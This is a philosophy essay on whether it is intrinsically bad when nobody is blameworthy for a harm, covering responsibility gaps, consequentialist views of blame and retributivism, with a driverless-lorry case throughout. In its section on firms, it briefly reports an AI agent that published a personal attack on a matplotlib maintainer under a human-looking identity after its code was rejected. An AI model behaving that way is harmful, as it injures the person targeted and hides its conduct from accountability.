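# Is it a moral cost in itself when no one is blameworthy for a harm?

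## What it means for no one to be blameworthy

When someone suffers a serious harm, other people usually want to know who is to blame, and sometimes nobody is. The intrinsic-cost claim is the view that the absence of a blameworthy person is bad in itself, over and above the harm and any effects on deterrence, compensation or trust. Philosophers who reject the claim can agree that the harm is bad and that having nobody to blame often has bad effects, but they deny that the absence is bad in itself. The dispute covers ordinary accidents and failed operations, but much recent writing concerns machines that learn from experience, because their mistakes can be hard to trace to anyone's fault.

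In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener asks who would be responsible if an AI-operated lorry, with no human driver, hit a pedestrian. Software engineers write the algorithms that steer the lorry and combine its sensor readings in rare conditions. A quality assurance team simulates unusual situations to expose weaknesses, compliance officers check the software against current standards, and interface designers decide how many alerts reach the user. Suppose the pedestrian dies even though everyone involved took due care. The engineers used sound methods, the testers looked for every failure that a competent tester would have looked for, and the user stayed as alert as the instructions required. The lorry hit the pedestrian because its software misread a combination of glare and road markings that nobody had reason to expect.

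### Cause, blame, answers and compensation

The question "Who is responsible for the death?" can mean several things, and the inquiry's findings settle only some of them. Being causally responsible for a death means having played a part in bringing it about. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, gives the example of a scientist who is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible as well. The lorry's engineers, testers and user are in the same position as the scientist with the fly in her eye. The lorry is also causally responsible for the death.

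A person is blameworthy when she has done something she could fairly be blamed for. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, take the core of blame to be an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the judgement that she is blameworthy. Blame in this sense is more than identifying a cause, as when a motorist blames the weather for a closed road. It often takes the form of resentment or indignation. The philosopher P. F. Strawson counted these, along with gratitude, among the "reactive attitudes", which are responses to the will that people show towards others.

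*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) lists three conditions of blameworthiness that philosophers widely accept, though philosophers disagree about the details. The person must be a moral agent, someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have performed the action or caused the result. And either she knew that she was doing wrong or that the consequences would be unacceptable, or she should have known. Even then she may have a defence. Someone with a justification does nothing wrong, such as a man who breaks his promise to help a friend move house because his mother needs urgent care. Someone with an excuse, such as dizziness, coercion or innocent ignorance, does something wrong but is not to blame for it. An exemption covers those who lack the capacity for moral control, such as small children. In the lorry case, the people involved either did nothing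 wrong or have the excuse of innocent ignorance. The lorry is exempt, on the usual view that such machines cannot respond to moral reasons.

Answerability is a duty to explain and justify what happened, and Kiener argues that a person can have this duty without being at fault. The lorry's makers might therefore owe the pedestrian's family an account of what they did. Liability is a duty to compensate. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates the moral duty to compensate from any legal one. Liability may also exist without fault, so the haulage firm might have to pay the family although nobody in the firm acted badly. The intrinsic-cost claim concerns only blameworthiness. A family that gets no explanation and no money has two serious complaints, and it would have both even if the inquiry had found a blameworthy engineer who refused to speak and could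 not pay.

### Harms that only look blameless

A blameless harm is one for which nobody is blameworthy. Impunity can look the same to the victim, but under impunity someone is blameworthy and escapes blame or punishment. If a manager had hidden a failed brake test and the firm's lawyers had kept it out of court, the pedestrian's death would not be blameless. Brink and Nelkin add that people can be blameworthy even when blaming them would be inappropriate, for instance because it would be counterproductive or because the accuser is guilty of the same fault. The fact that nobody blames anyone is therefore poor evidence that nobody is blameworthy.

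A harm can also be someone's fault even if nobody can find the culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a walker who treads in chewing gum and looks round for someone to blame. Whoever dropped the gum is long gone but still did wrong. The walker just doesn't know who it was, whereas the pedestrian's family in the lorry case could know everything and still have nobody to blame.

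Cases in which fault is spread over many people are harder to classify. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. According to the handbook chapter, several people were morally responsible, and the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what and how far. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a different reading by the philosopher Philip Pettit, who stresses that the courts failed to identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. On Pettit's reading, the individual faults add up to less blame than the disaster seems to call for, but that still leaves some blame. Königs considers only cases in which responsibility disappears altogether, and the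 intrinsic-cost claim, in its plainest form, is also about those cases.

The opposite mistake is to declare a harm blameless too soon. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a drunk driver may lack control at the moment of the crash and still be to blame, because he could have stayed out of the car. Blame may also lie with someone far from the scene. When a factory machine injures a worker, the operators may have an excuse while the safety officers, who never put the required measures in place, have none. A driverless lorry has no operators in this sense, so the people to examine are those who designed, built, tested and licensed it.

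The handbook chapter takes this line of thought much further. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control of the car at that moment but knew the risk on setting out, and the chapter treats this knowledge as enough for responsibility. By the same reasoning, the occupant of a self-driving car, who knows that such cars can hit people, is a fair candidate for punishment when one of them does. This seems too strong. Every careful motorist knows that careful motorists sometimes kill, and if knowledge of a risk were enough, hardly any harm from a risky activity would be blameless. If the driver with epilepsy is to blame, it is because the risk was too high. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also make blame depend on whether the risk was acceptable. Their sober driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes, without negligence or recklessness.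 She is not to blame, however tragic the result, because her driving fell within the range of morally acceptable risk. The same is true in the lorry case, provided that putting the lorry on the road was an acceptable risk.

### Bad in itself, and bad on balance

Some things are bad only because of their effects. Losing a train ticket is bad because the traveller has to buy another, whereas pain is bad even if nothing follows from it. Having no one to blame can clearly be bad because of its effects. Manufacturers who expect no blame may take fewer precautions (though Königs doubts that this is a serious worry), victims may struggle to get compensation, and the public may lose trust in the institutions that let the harm happen. These effects don't support the intrinsic-cost claim, which is true only if something bad would remain without them. Even if inspections and insurance made the lorry's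 makers as careful, and the family as well provided for, as blame ever could, a defender of the claim would still think it bad that nobody was blameworthy.

Even if it is bad in itself that no one is blameworthy, that need not settle what anyone should do. A pro tanto reason, such as a promise to help a friend move house, counts for something, but other reasons can outweigh it. A decisive reason settles the matter. Da Silva notes that the absence of a responsible person might be bad in one respect without being bad all things considered. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called for a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody would be responsible for what they did. If driverless lorries killed far fewer pedestrians than lorries with drivers, the lives saved would outweigh a modest pro tanto reason against using them, but a decisive reason would still rule them out.

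### Two versions of the claim

On the broad version of the claim, the cost arises whenever no one is blameworthy for a harm. On the narrow version, it arises only if there was also no accountable decision-maker, meaning someone who made the decision and would have been blameworthy had they made it badly.

Suppose a surgeon operates with full skill but loses the patient to a complication that no one could have prevented. Nobody is blameworthy, so on the broad version the death carries a cost beyond the loss of the patient. On the narrow version it carries no extra cost, because the surgeon made the decisions and would have been blameworthy if she had made them carelessly. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. On the broad version, that death and the death under the driverless lorry both carry the extra cost,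 but on the narrow version only the driverless case can.

The broad version covers even deaths in storms and floods, which are blameless harms whenever people have taken all reasonable precautions. Da Silva reports that all parties to the debate think it unreasonable to expect anyone to bear moral responsibility for these deaths. A defender can answer that something may be bad even when nobody could reasonably expect otherwise, as an early death from an incurable disease is. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the absence of blame is a very common misfortune, and it doesn't distinguish harms caused by machines from other blameless harms.

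The narrow version singles them out and excludes storms, because a storm involves no decision. But it is unclear which decision counts. Somebody chose to put the driverless lorry on the road, and that person would have been blameworthy for doing so recklessly. If the choice to deploy is enough, the lorry case has an accountable decision-maker, and the narrow version applies to almost nothing. If only the choice of this movement at this moment counts, no person made it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, raises the same problem about weapons. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone has no control over which people it bombs but does control whether there is a risk of wrongful bombing, and Himmelreich argues that this control partly grounds the commander's responsibility. Defenders of the narrow version therefore have to explain why it matters that nobody made the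 particular choice when somebody was responsible for the risk.

### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers usually discuss the machine cases under the name "responsibility gap", which goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with an accident that isn't puzzling. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a twenty-minute signal delay, when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, estimates how hard each stretch was, and uses this data to choose its own route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can point out that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle collected the decisive data only after landing. In another of his examples, a robot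 dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and collides with a small child.

Matthias bases his explanation on control. People normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it does not. But a learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so he argues that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He concludes that the usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer fit our sense of justice. Yet nobody was at fault when the remote-controlled vehicle in his example fell into a hole, and he saw no threat to justice there. Later writers have tried to identify how the learning machine's case differs.

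Königs gives two conditions. An autonomous system does something for which no one, including the system, is responsible, and no one is responsible because the system is autonomous. By "responsible" he means that someone can justly be blamed or praised. He treats a third condition, that people want to hold somebody to account, as optional. The philosopher John Danaher makes that desire central to what he calls a retribution gap, in which people want someone punished for a harm but no one is a fitting target.

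Königs also argues that gaps can arise only where the harm does not result from carelessness or malice. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks is blameworthy when it injures bystanders, however unpredictable the vehicle was. According to Königs, believers in gaps still need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but is blameless because the machine is autonomous.

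Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap by three conditions: a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible, does something; no one is responsible for it; and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition excludes floods and landslides. The third is close to the narrow version of the intrinsic-cost claim but does not match it. Suppose a drone bombs surrendering soldiers through a mistake that a careful pilot would also have made. The pilot would have been blameless, so if "responsible" means blameworthy, there is no gap on Himmelreich's definition, even though no person decided to bomb. Königs objects that the comparison with a human is too loose to apply, because for anything a machine does one can imagine a human who would be responsible for it and another who would not. Himmelreich himself raises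 the case of animals, which are also minimal agents. Hardly anyone thinks a moral problem arises each time an animal does damage, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that gaps are bad as such.

Some definitions of "responsibility gap" make badness part of the meaning. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer speak of a gap where it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible but the ordinary practice of assigning responsibility identifies no one. Champagne's reply to Königs, *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Such definitions settle by wording that gaps are bad, but they leave open whether any blameless harm is a gap, and Königs is happy to say that, on such a definition, none is. A neutral definition leaves open whether gaps are bad. It says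 that a responsibility gap exists when no one is responsible for a harm because an autonomous system, and not a person, produced it.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates them. According to Da Silva's summary, he holds that other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some of the apparent cases. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that a reason to do something implies that one can do it. It follows that whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, so no case can meet the definition. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*,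 proposes replacing the concept with two others, one for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and one for misalignments of control.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older one. One side thinks we hold people responsible because they are responsible, and the other thinks people are responsible because we have a practice of holding them responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who takes the second view and also believes that responsibility gaps exist.

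The incoherence argument depends on blame being fitting. Blame is not fitting when a harm is blameless, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that some of the harms machines do are accidents of this kind. So even the firmest opponents of responsibility gaps leave room for the intrinsic-cost claim, which is that if a harm is blameless, that is bad in itself. Blameless harms would happen fairly often even without machines that learn, since careful drivers hit pedestrians and careful surgeons lose patients.

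## Consequentialism and the effects of blame

Consequentialism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Consequentialists have mostly judged blame as they judge other acts, by whether it helps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, utilitarians hold that social benefits justify praise and blame. The rival view is that people can simply deserve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers illustrate the difference by imagining a divine judge who punishes people after death, when punishment can no longer do any good. Someone who believes in desert might approve, but a typical consequentialist would see no point in it.

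The same consequentialist would reason this way about the careful surgeon who loses a patient, or the driverless lorry that kills a pedestrian. If nobody is blameworthy for the pedestrian's death, the absence of blame is a loss only of whatever blame would have achieved, such as safer lorries or a public that trusts them, and it is no loss if blame would have achieved nothing.

### Blame as a tool

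Smart (1961), in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, illustrates the view with two schoolboys. Tommy is so stupid that no threat, promise or punishment would make him do better next time. The other boy is lazy, and a schoolmaster can get him to do his homework by threatening him. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, takes Smart to mean that blame is right when it improves the behaviour of the person blamed, and that a responsible agent is someone whom praise and blame can influence, which includes the lazy boy but not Tommy. Smart's account works even if determinism is true, that is, if earlier causes fix everything people do, because the schoolmaster's threat can still cause the boy to work, whatever made him lazy.

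If the people worth blaming are those whom blame would improve, there is almost no room for the claim that it is a moral cost in itself when no one is blameworthy for a harm. Telling off the lorry's engineers and testers would not make them more careful, since they were already as careful as anyone could ask. On this view, a harm with no one worth blaming is one that blame could not have helped with. The bad things about the case are that the pedestrian died and that nobody knew how to prevent it.

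Strawson complained that success in regulating behaviour was "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. An owner who punishes a dog may change its behaviour, but she is not holding it responsible. Later instrumentalists revised the theory in response. Manuel Vargas, Victoria McGeer and Richard Arneson think that the purpose of blame is to make people more sensitive to moral reasons, which changes how they think as well as what they do. Vargas also judges blame by the effects of the whole practice, so a particular act of blame can be justified even if it does no good, provided that the practice makes people better than the alternatives would. Jefferson adds that people need not aim at improvement when they blame. Someone who resents a friend's betrayal without calculating the effects may do more good than someone who does.

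On the revised theory, blameless harms could have a bad effect that Smart's account leaves out. McGeer and Pettit argue that people become competent moral agents partly by expecting to have to justify themselves to others. If machines made most of the risky decisions that drivers and nurses make now, fewer people would have to explain themselves, and some might get worse at deciding. This is a guess about psychology, and it concerns a large shift in who decides, since a single blameless death would not change the practice of people justifying themselves to each other.

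Another objection to the theory is that if blame is justified partly by its effects on everyone else, it might sometimes be right to blame a person who is not responsible, as an example to others. Jefferson replies that in practice blaming such people does not improve others' moral agency. If it did, an instrumentalist could blame the lorry's careful engineers and get the benefits of blame after all.

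In *Why Blame?*, Gardner rejects the idea that blame is a tool. Reproaching someone is an action, so we can ask whether it works. Blame itself is an attitude, like trust or belief, and what matters about an attitude is whether it fits its object. A belief that keeps someone awake at night may still be true and well supported. Likewise, a probation officer's tendency to blame may interfere with her work even though the people she blames are blameworthy. That gives her a reason to control the feeling but doesn't make it mistaken. Gardner also denies that blame matters because of the penalties that come with it. He argues that nobody has any reason to attach penalties to blameworthiness unless it already matters.

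Jefferson accepts part of this, agreeing that whether an action showed ill will depends on the past and that the effects of blame bear only on how to respond. The deeper disagreement is about why blameworthiness matters. Gardner answers that people could not judge each other without it. To call someone dishonest or unreliable is to say that something she did reflects badly on her, and friendship, politics and history would be impossible without such judgements. This is a good reason to care whether the lorry's engineers were careless, but not a reason to regret that they weren't.

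### What the practice of blaming achieves

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) reduces the purposes that philosophers have found for praise and blame to two. Holding people responsible encourages them to behave responsibly, which prevents harm. It also gets wrongdoers to apologise, make repairs and reform. Both serve cooperation, because people can work together when they can rely on each other to keep to shared standards.

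Gogoshin thinks blame often does this badly. People with addictions may find it harder to change when others blame them. Blame also teaches people to avoid blame, so that a motorist keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine, without thinking about the people he might hit. And people may blame a wrongdoer further for failing to make amends he can't afford.

Two of Gogoshin's examples come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early years, managers blamed individual workers for faults and sacked them, so workers hid their mistakes and cars left the assembly line with several defects. The company later began to treat reports of small faults as useful and to look for their causes in the manufacturing process, and it became known for quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors fell sharply. Neither example has a comparison group, and Toyota's reform also included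 listening to workers' advice, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending blame.

They also concern blaming people, which is different from people being blameworthy. Some Toyota workers were presumably careless on some days, both before and after the change. A firm can stop blaming careless workers or start blaming careful ones. The effects that interest consequentialists follow from what people do and expect others to do, and may be much the same whether or not anyone is at fault. Königs makes a related point, that the unpleasantness of being blamed is what discourages people.

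Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that AI itself causes them or that they threaten anything worth keeping. Engineers can reform a machine more easily than anyone can reform a person, and they can estimate how often it will fail and restrict its use accordingly. The people involved can still make repairs. Gogoshin's main fear is that someone will put a system to work too early or for the wrong purpose. The remedy is to control the system in advance and ensure that the people affected know how often it fails and agree to its use. The claim that machines are easier to reform is about engineering and may be too hopeful, but if it is wrong, the result is more accidents, which consequentialists already count.

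Trust is a harder case. Gogoshin cites the psychologists Molly Crockett, Jim Everett and David Pizarro, who say that people prefer to trust someone whose moral decisions come from feelings such as guilt and empathy over someone who weighs costs and benefits. Driverless lorries have no such feelings, so the public might distrust them however safe they were. But finding an engineer blameworthy would hardly make people trust the lorries more. Confidence that the inquiry would have found any fault would help, and people can have that confidence even when no one was to blame.

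### Do responsibility gaps remove the incentive to take care?

The most common worry about effects is that people who cannot be blamed will stop being careful. Königs divides this worry into three, according to which disincentive might disappear: blame, a moral duty to compensate the victim, or punishment. As he reconstructs the reasoning, it is unjust to blame or punish people who are not responsible for a harm, or to make them pay for it. Since nobody ought to do what is unjust, the makers and users of autonomous systems would face none of these disincentives in a responsibility gap, and they could be careless or even malicious with impunity.

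Königs argues that a gap cannot excuse careless people, because his "plausibility constraint" rules out gaps where the harm is due to carelessness or malice. If an engineer skips a month of testing and the lorry kills someone as a result, others may justly blame her, make her pay and punish her. She therefore has the same reason to do the tests as the engineer of an ordinary lorry. A gap could protect only people who took due care, and they have already done what the disincentives were meant to make them do.

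Königs adds that two versions of the worry rest on a further doubtful assumption. It is close to a tautology that people who are not responsible don't deserve blame. It is much less obvious that they should never have to pay, or that the state may never punish them as a deterrent. So even if a machine's autonomy did make careless people blameless, there might still be a just way to discourage them. (Königs also answers arguments about respect and about the rules of war, which don't depend on incentives.)

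This seems to answer the worry about carelessness, but it applies less well to precautions that go beyond due care. Once a firm has run every test a competent tester would run, fear of blame gives it no reason to invent a better test or to send out fewer lorries at night, although either might save lives. A firm that had to compensate the family after every death, whether or not it was at fault, would have such a reason. Königs's remark that it may be just to make people pay when they are not responsible would allow for this requirement. Haulage firms with human drivers have the same weak incentive, so the problem does not come from machines.

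Königs also admits that, in practice, it may be unclear what due care requires with a new and unpredictable technology. He compares engineers who deliberately alter the climate and then have to say how much caution would have been enough. Some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less, and a careless firm may gamble that nobody will be able to show that it fell short. Königs discusses the disincentives that people may justly face, but deterrence depends on the ones they expect to face. A firm that expects to get away with carelessness is hoping for impunity, which is possible only if somebody in the firm is blameworthy.

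### Champagne's objections

Champagne thinks Königs cannot both accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. The objection is partly about words, since Matthias could have called the gap "the responsibility problem", and then nobody would have accepted that it existed but denied that it was a problem. Champagne also argues that people don't revise their moral practices without cause, so philosophers' current debate about how to redirect blame is itself a sign of a problem, if only in the sense that the relation between mind and body is a problem.

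The verbal argument only moves the question into the definition of a gap, since the pedestrian's family is in the same situation whether or not the death counts as one. Champagne would see it as progress if Königs simply denied that there were any gaps, and that would make the debate tidier. But a puzzle for philosophers may not be a misfortune for anyone else, and it takes a further argument to show that a harm is worse because no one is blameworthy for it.

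Champagne argues that the ability to assign responsibility is good because it helps people to discourage harm, so the inability to assign it must be bad. This argument appeals only to the effects of assigning responsibility, so it doesn't show that the absence of a blameworthy person is a moral cost in itself. It is also doubtful that anyone in the lorry case has lost the ability to assign responsibility. The inquiry examined everyone involved and correctly concluded that no one was at fault, just as a doctor can find no disease in a healthy patient and still be able to diagnose diseases.

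The objection about autonomy is more serious because it challenges the core of Königs's argument. Champagne distinguishes a "highly" autonomous machine from a truly autonomous one, whose particular acts do not depend on its makers. Nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, just as parents cannot do this for their adult children. If such a robot began to murder people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Champagne therefore argues that it makes no sense to say the harm was "due to" somebody's carelessness, so Königs's constraint does not apply. The makers can excuse themselves by pointing to the missing causal link. The only useful pressure comes before release, when people can refuse to build such machines or insist that someone accept the consequences in advance.

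But Champagne also says that AI systems have tendencies. A lift that learns will tend to produce short waits, although its manufacturer cannot predict which floor it will go to next. If machines have tendencies, careful training and testing can change them. An engineer can halve the number of people her lorries hit without being able to predict any particular collision, and one who doesn't bother to test can be careless in the ordinary way. If nothing anyone did before release affected how often the machine killed people, blame could not make it safer. Blame could still discourage people from releasing it, and Champagne agrees that they can be answerable for that. In both cases, people still have an incentive to take care wherever care would help. Champagne's example of a missing link is also hypothetical, since Champagne says in the same paper that nobody has yet built robots that make their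 own decisions.

Champagne makes a similar complaint against Huzeyfe Demirtas, who wrote *AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic*. In a 2023 dissertation that Champagne quotes, Demirtas imagines a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow and kills someone. She is not responsible for the death, and Demirtas thinks the same is true of a careful person who uses AI that goes wrong. A fatal mistake by a drone is "no different than any other unfortunate case" in which things go wrong despite precautions. If so, the gap is not new, because people have blamelessly caused harm for as long as they have had weapons and tools, and they will continue to do so.

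Champagne replies that an arrow can only malfunction, whereas an autonomous machine can do something terrible while working as its makers intended. Champagne thinks a better comparison is the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose their own direction. Champagne is right that no sensible police force would issue it, but the obvious reason is that the bullets would hit the wrong people, which is a bad effect. Champagne adds that no policy follows from Demirtas's calm attitude. Perhaps no special policy does, but the ordinary ones still apply. Regulators can demand tests, withdraw a lorry that hits too many people and require its owners to insure it, without deciding whether a responsibility gap is a problem.

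### Firms with nobody to blame

Königs's argument assumes that people will still be able to tell who has been careless, but some organisations may prefer that they can't. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, looked for conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. They reviewed fifteen academic papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with people who work on AI, including engineers, lawyers and researchers. They found that those involved shift accountability through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, and that commercial pressure makes accountability a lower priority. One interviewee spoke of "accountability washing". Another said that start-ups "do not really care", because they know the market's attention is on larger companies. A third imagined AI developers saying they had only used somebody else's component, the way an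 aircraft maker blames its supplier.

The evidence for deliberate evasion is thinner than such remarks suggest. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish deliberate evasion from unconscious failures, as when staff defer to a machine, and from failures by default, as when developers have never heard of the standards that apply to them. Failures by default appeared in 20 interview passages and in none of the academic papers. The claim that organisations protect themselves by describing AI as inevitable, or as too complex to govern, appeared in 27 passages from the papers and only four from the interviews, so it comes mainly from academics. The researchers also collected the interviews for a broader project, and their counts measure how much material supports each theme, not how common the practice is.

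A case in the same study shows how easily a lack of accountability can be mistaken for a lack of blame. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source AI system, submitted code to the software library matplotlib. When the project rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. It used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer had nobody to hold to account, but the harm was not necessarily blameless. If the operator had been careless in deploying the agent, they were blameworthy all along, like the unknown person who dropped the chewing gum. If the operator had taken due care, identifying them would not have made them blameworthy.

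*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a larger dispute, in which families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth Group in 2023. They allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The case was still going on when Killoran and Park wrote about it in April 2026. On either account, someone was accountable for the decisions. If the families are right, managers who kept the tool in use are blameworthy, and if the company is right, the reviewers would be blameworthy for any decisions they made badly.

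A chapter on military AI, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), generalises from this kind of case, attributing any accountability gap that AI creates to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That is too strong if "any" includes the lorry that misread an unexpected combination of glare and road markings. But where an institution did choose to make its decisions untraceable, people can be blamed for that choice. The resulting impunity is bad on consequentialist grounds, because people who expect to escape blame will take less care. Harms that really are blameless may contribute to this indirectly, because the more often the public hears, correctly, that nobody was at fault, the easier it is for a careless firm to say the same.

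Killoran and Park also propose treating misdirected blame as evidence. People often blame the algorithm, which cannot be responsible for anything, but their complaints can still be informative. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, and "I couldn't change what it decided" points to a loss of human control. Investigators can follow these clues to the people who designed or bought the system, even if it turns out that no one was at fault. At least this benefit of blame therefore does not depend on finding a blameworthy person.

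### What a consequentialist can count as good

Consequentialists can still accept the intrinsic-cost claim. They think people should bring about the best outcome, but they need a separate theory of which outcomes are good. Utilitarians think that only well-being is good in itself, so for them the absence of a blameworthy person can matter only through its effects on well-being. Other consequentialists count more things as good in themselves, such as knowledge, equality or friendship. One who included accountability would think that its absence made an outcome worse even if everyone's well-being were the same.

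Instrumentalists about blame rarely say that it is a moral cost in itself when no one is blameworthy for a harm, though Jefferson comes close. Jefferson thinks that people who don't calculate the effects of their blame can have closer relationships, and calls this "a worthwhile outcome in its own right". But the good here is the relationship. Two friends can resent and forgive each other for years, and have everything Jefferson values, without anyone being blameworthy for a particular road accident.

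A consequentialist who defends the intrinsic-cost claim also has to describe the missing good carefully. If she says it is good in itself for someone to be blameworthy whenever there is a harm, then when the pedestrian was going to die anyway, she has some reason to hope that an engineer was careless. Since she thinks people should promote what is good, she also has some reason to encourage the carelessness. She can avoid this by adopting the narrow version of the claim, on which the good is having an accountable decision-maker. A hospital or haulage firm can promote that good without anyone doing wrong, by giving a named person the authority and information to decide. She would still have to give up this good whenever enough lives depended on doing so, because it is one good among others.

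## Retributivism and what wrongdoers deserve

Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, and that it is good or right for them to get what they deserve even if nobody benefits. This gives retributivists a reason to care about blame that has nothing to do with deterrence or trust, so they seem the most likely to support the view that it is bad in itself when no one is blameworthy for a harm. If it is good that the guilty suffer for causing a death, it may seem that something good is missing when a pedestrian dies and nobody is guilty.

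In this debate, what a person deserves is what her own conduct makes fitting for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists accept three principles. First, people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong. Second, it is right, or good in itself, for someone with the authority to punish them to do so. Third, nobody may punish people who don't deserve it, or punish anyone more than she deserves. Most retributivists write about punishment, but one can hold a similar view about blame. On that view, a manager who hides a failed brake test deserves other people's resentment, and it is good in itself for her to get it.

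### Desert for its own sake

Immanuel Kant gave the classic example in 1797. The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant thought that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and "bloodguilt" does not cling to the people for letting him off. The execution would not benefit the society, which is about to stop existing.

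A modern example removes the benefits of punishment more carefully. A judge has to sentence a man convicted of rape. An illness has left him unable to commit violent crimes, and he is rich enough to have no motive for other crimes. The judge could send him to enjoy himself on a tropical island if he regularly puts on prison clothes for a video that convinces the public he is suffering. If nobody could discover the trick, it would deter other people as well as a real sentence would. Many people still think this arrangement would be unjust.

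Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who wrote *Placing Blame* (1997), built the best-known modern version of retributivism on judgements like this one. He holds that "the guilty receiving their just deserts is an intrinsic good" and that desert is a sufficient reason to punish, though other considerations can outweigh it when the wrong is minor. Mitchell Berman points out that the theory can be read as saying either that punishment itself is good, or that wrongdoers' suffering in proportion to their guilt is good and punishment is a means to it. Moore also argues from his own case. He hopes that if he had committed some horrible crime, he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment, and he thinks it condescending to expect less of other offenders.

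Critics reply that guilt might be enough without punishment, and that people are allowed to do things to themselves that others may not do to them. T. M. Scanlon finds it morally repugnant to call anyone's suffering good in itself. Hanna, in *Two Claims About Desert*, resists the claim that it is always intrinsically good when people get what they deserve. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, doubts that "justice" names a good that could settle the matter. People agree on only a small part of what the word means, and if retributivists define it by their own theory, they should admit that a punishment can be just in their sense and still be wrong.

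If these objections succeed, there is nothing good about the guilty getting what they deserve, so desert does not support the intrinsic-cost claim. The claim is most likely to be true if Moore is right, so we can assume he is and ask what follows for harms that are nobody's fault.

### Three worlds

In three imagined worlds, a driverless lorry kills the same pedestrian. In the world with punishment, a manager hid a failed brake test, and a court gives her the sentence she deserves. In the world with impunity, she hid the test but is not punished. In the blameless world, everyone involved took due care.

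Retributivists rank the world with punishment above the world with impunity. In the world with impunity, the manager doesn't get the punishment she deserves, and on Moore's view this is bad even if punishing her would do nobody any good. In the blameless world, nobody deserves punishment, so this complaint does not apply.

To place the blameless world in the ranking, we need to know how suffering, which is normally bad, could improve anything. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that some wholes are "organic unities", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but wickedness together with pain may be less bad than wickedness alone.

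Some invented numbers illustrate this. They leave out the pedestrian's death, which happens in all three worlds. The manager's wrongdoing counts as −10 and her suffering in prison as −5. If values simply added up, punishing her would make things worse, −15 rather than −10. But if the fit between her wrongdoing and her suffering is worth +8, the world with punishment totals −7, which is better than impunity at −10. The blameless world contains no wrongdoing and no punishment, so it totals 0 and is the best of the three.

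The world with punishment would be better than the blameless world only if the fit were worth more than +15. G. E. Moore left open whether punished wickedness could ever be a positive good. But a retributivist who accepted a value that high would have to think it better for a manager to hide a test and go to prison for it than to do her job, although the pedestrian dies either way. That is hard to believe, and retributivists don't need to believe it. Michael Moore's tropical island case compares a punished offender with an unpunished one, and the intuition it prompts is only about those two outcomes.

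A retributivist can think it important that wrongdoers get what they deserve without wanting there to be wrongdoers. Promises are similar. It is better to keep a promise than to break it, but someone who has made no promise has not failed to keep one, and nobody should make promises just to have more to keep.

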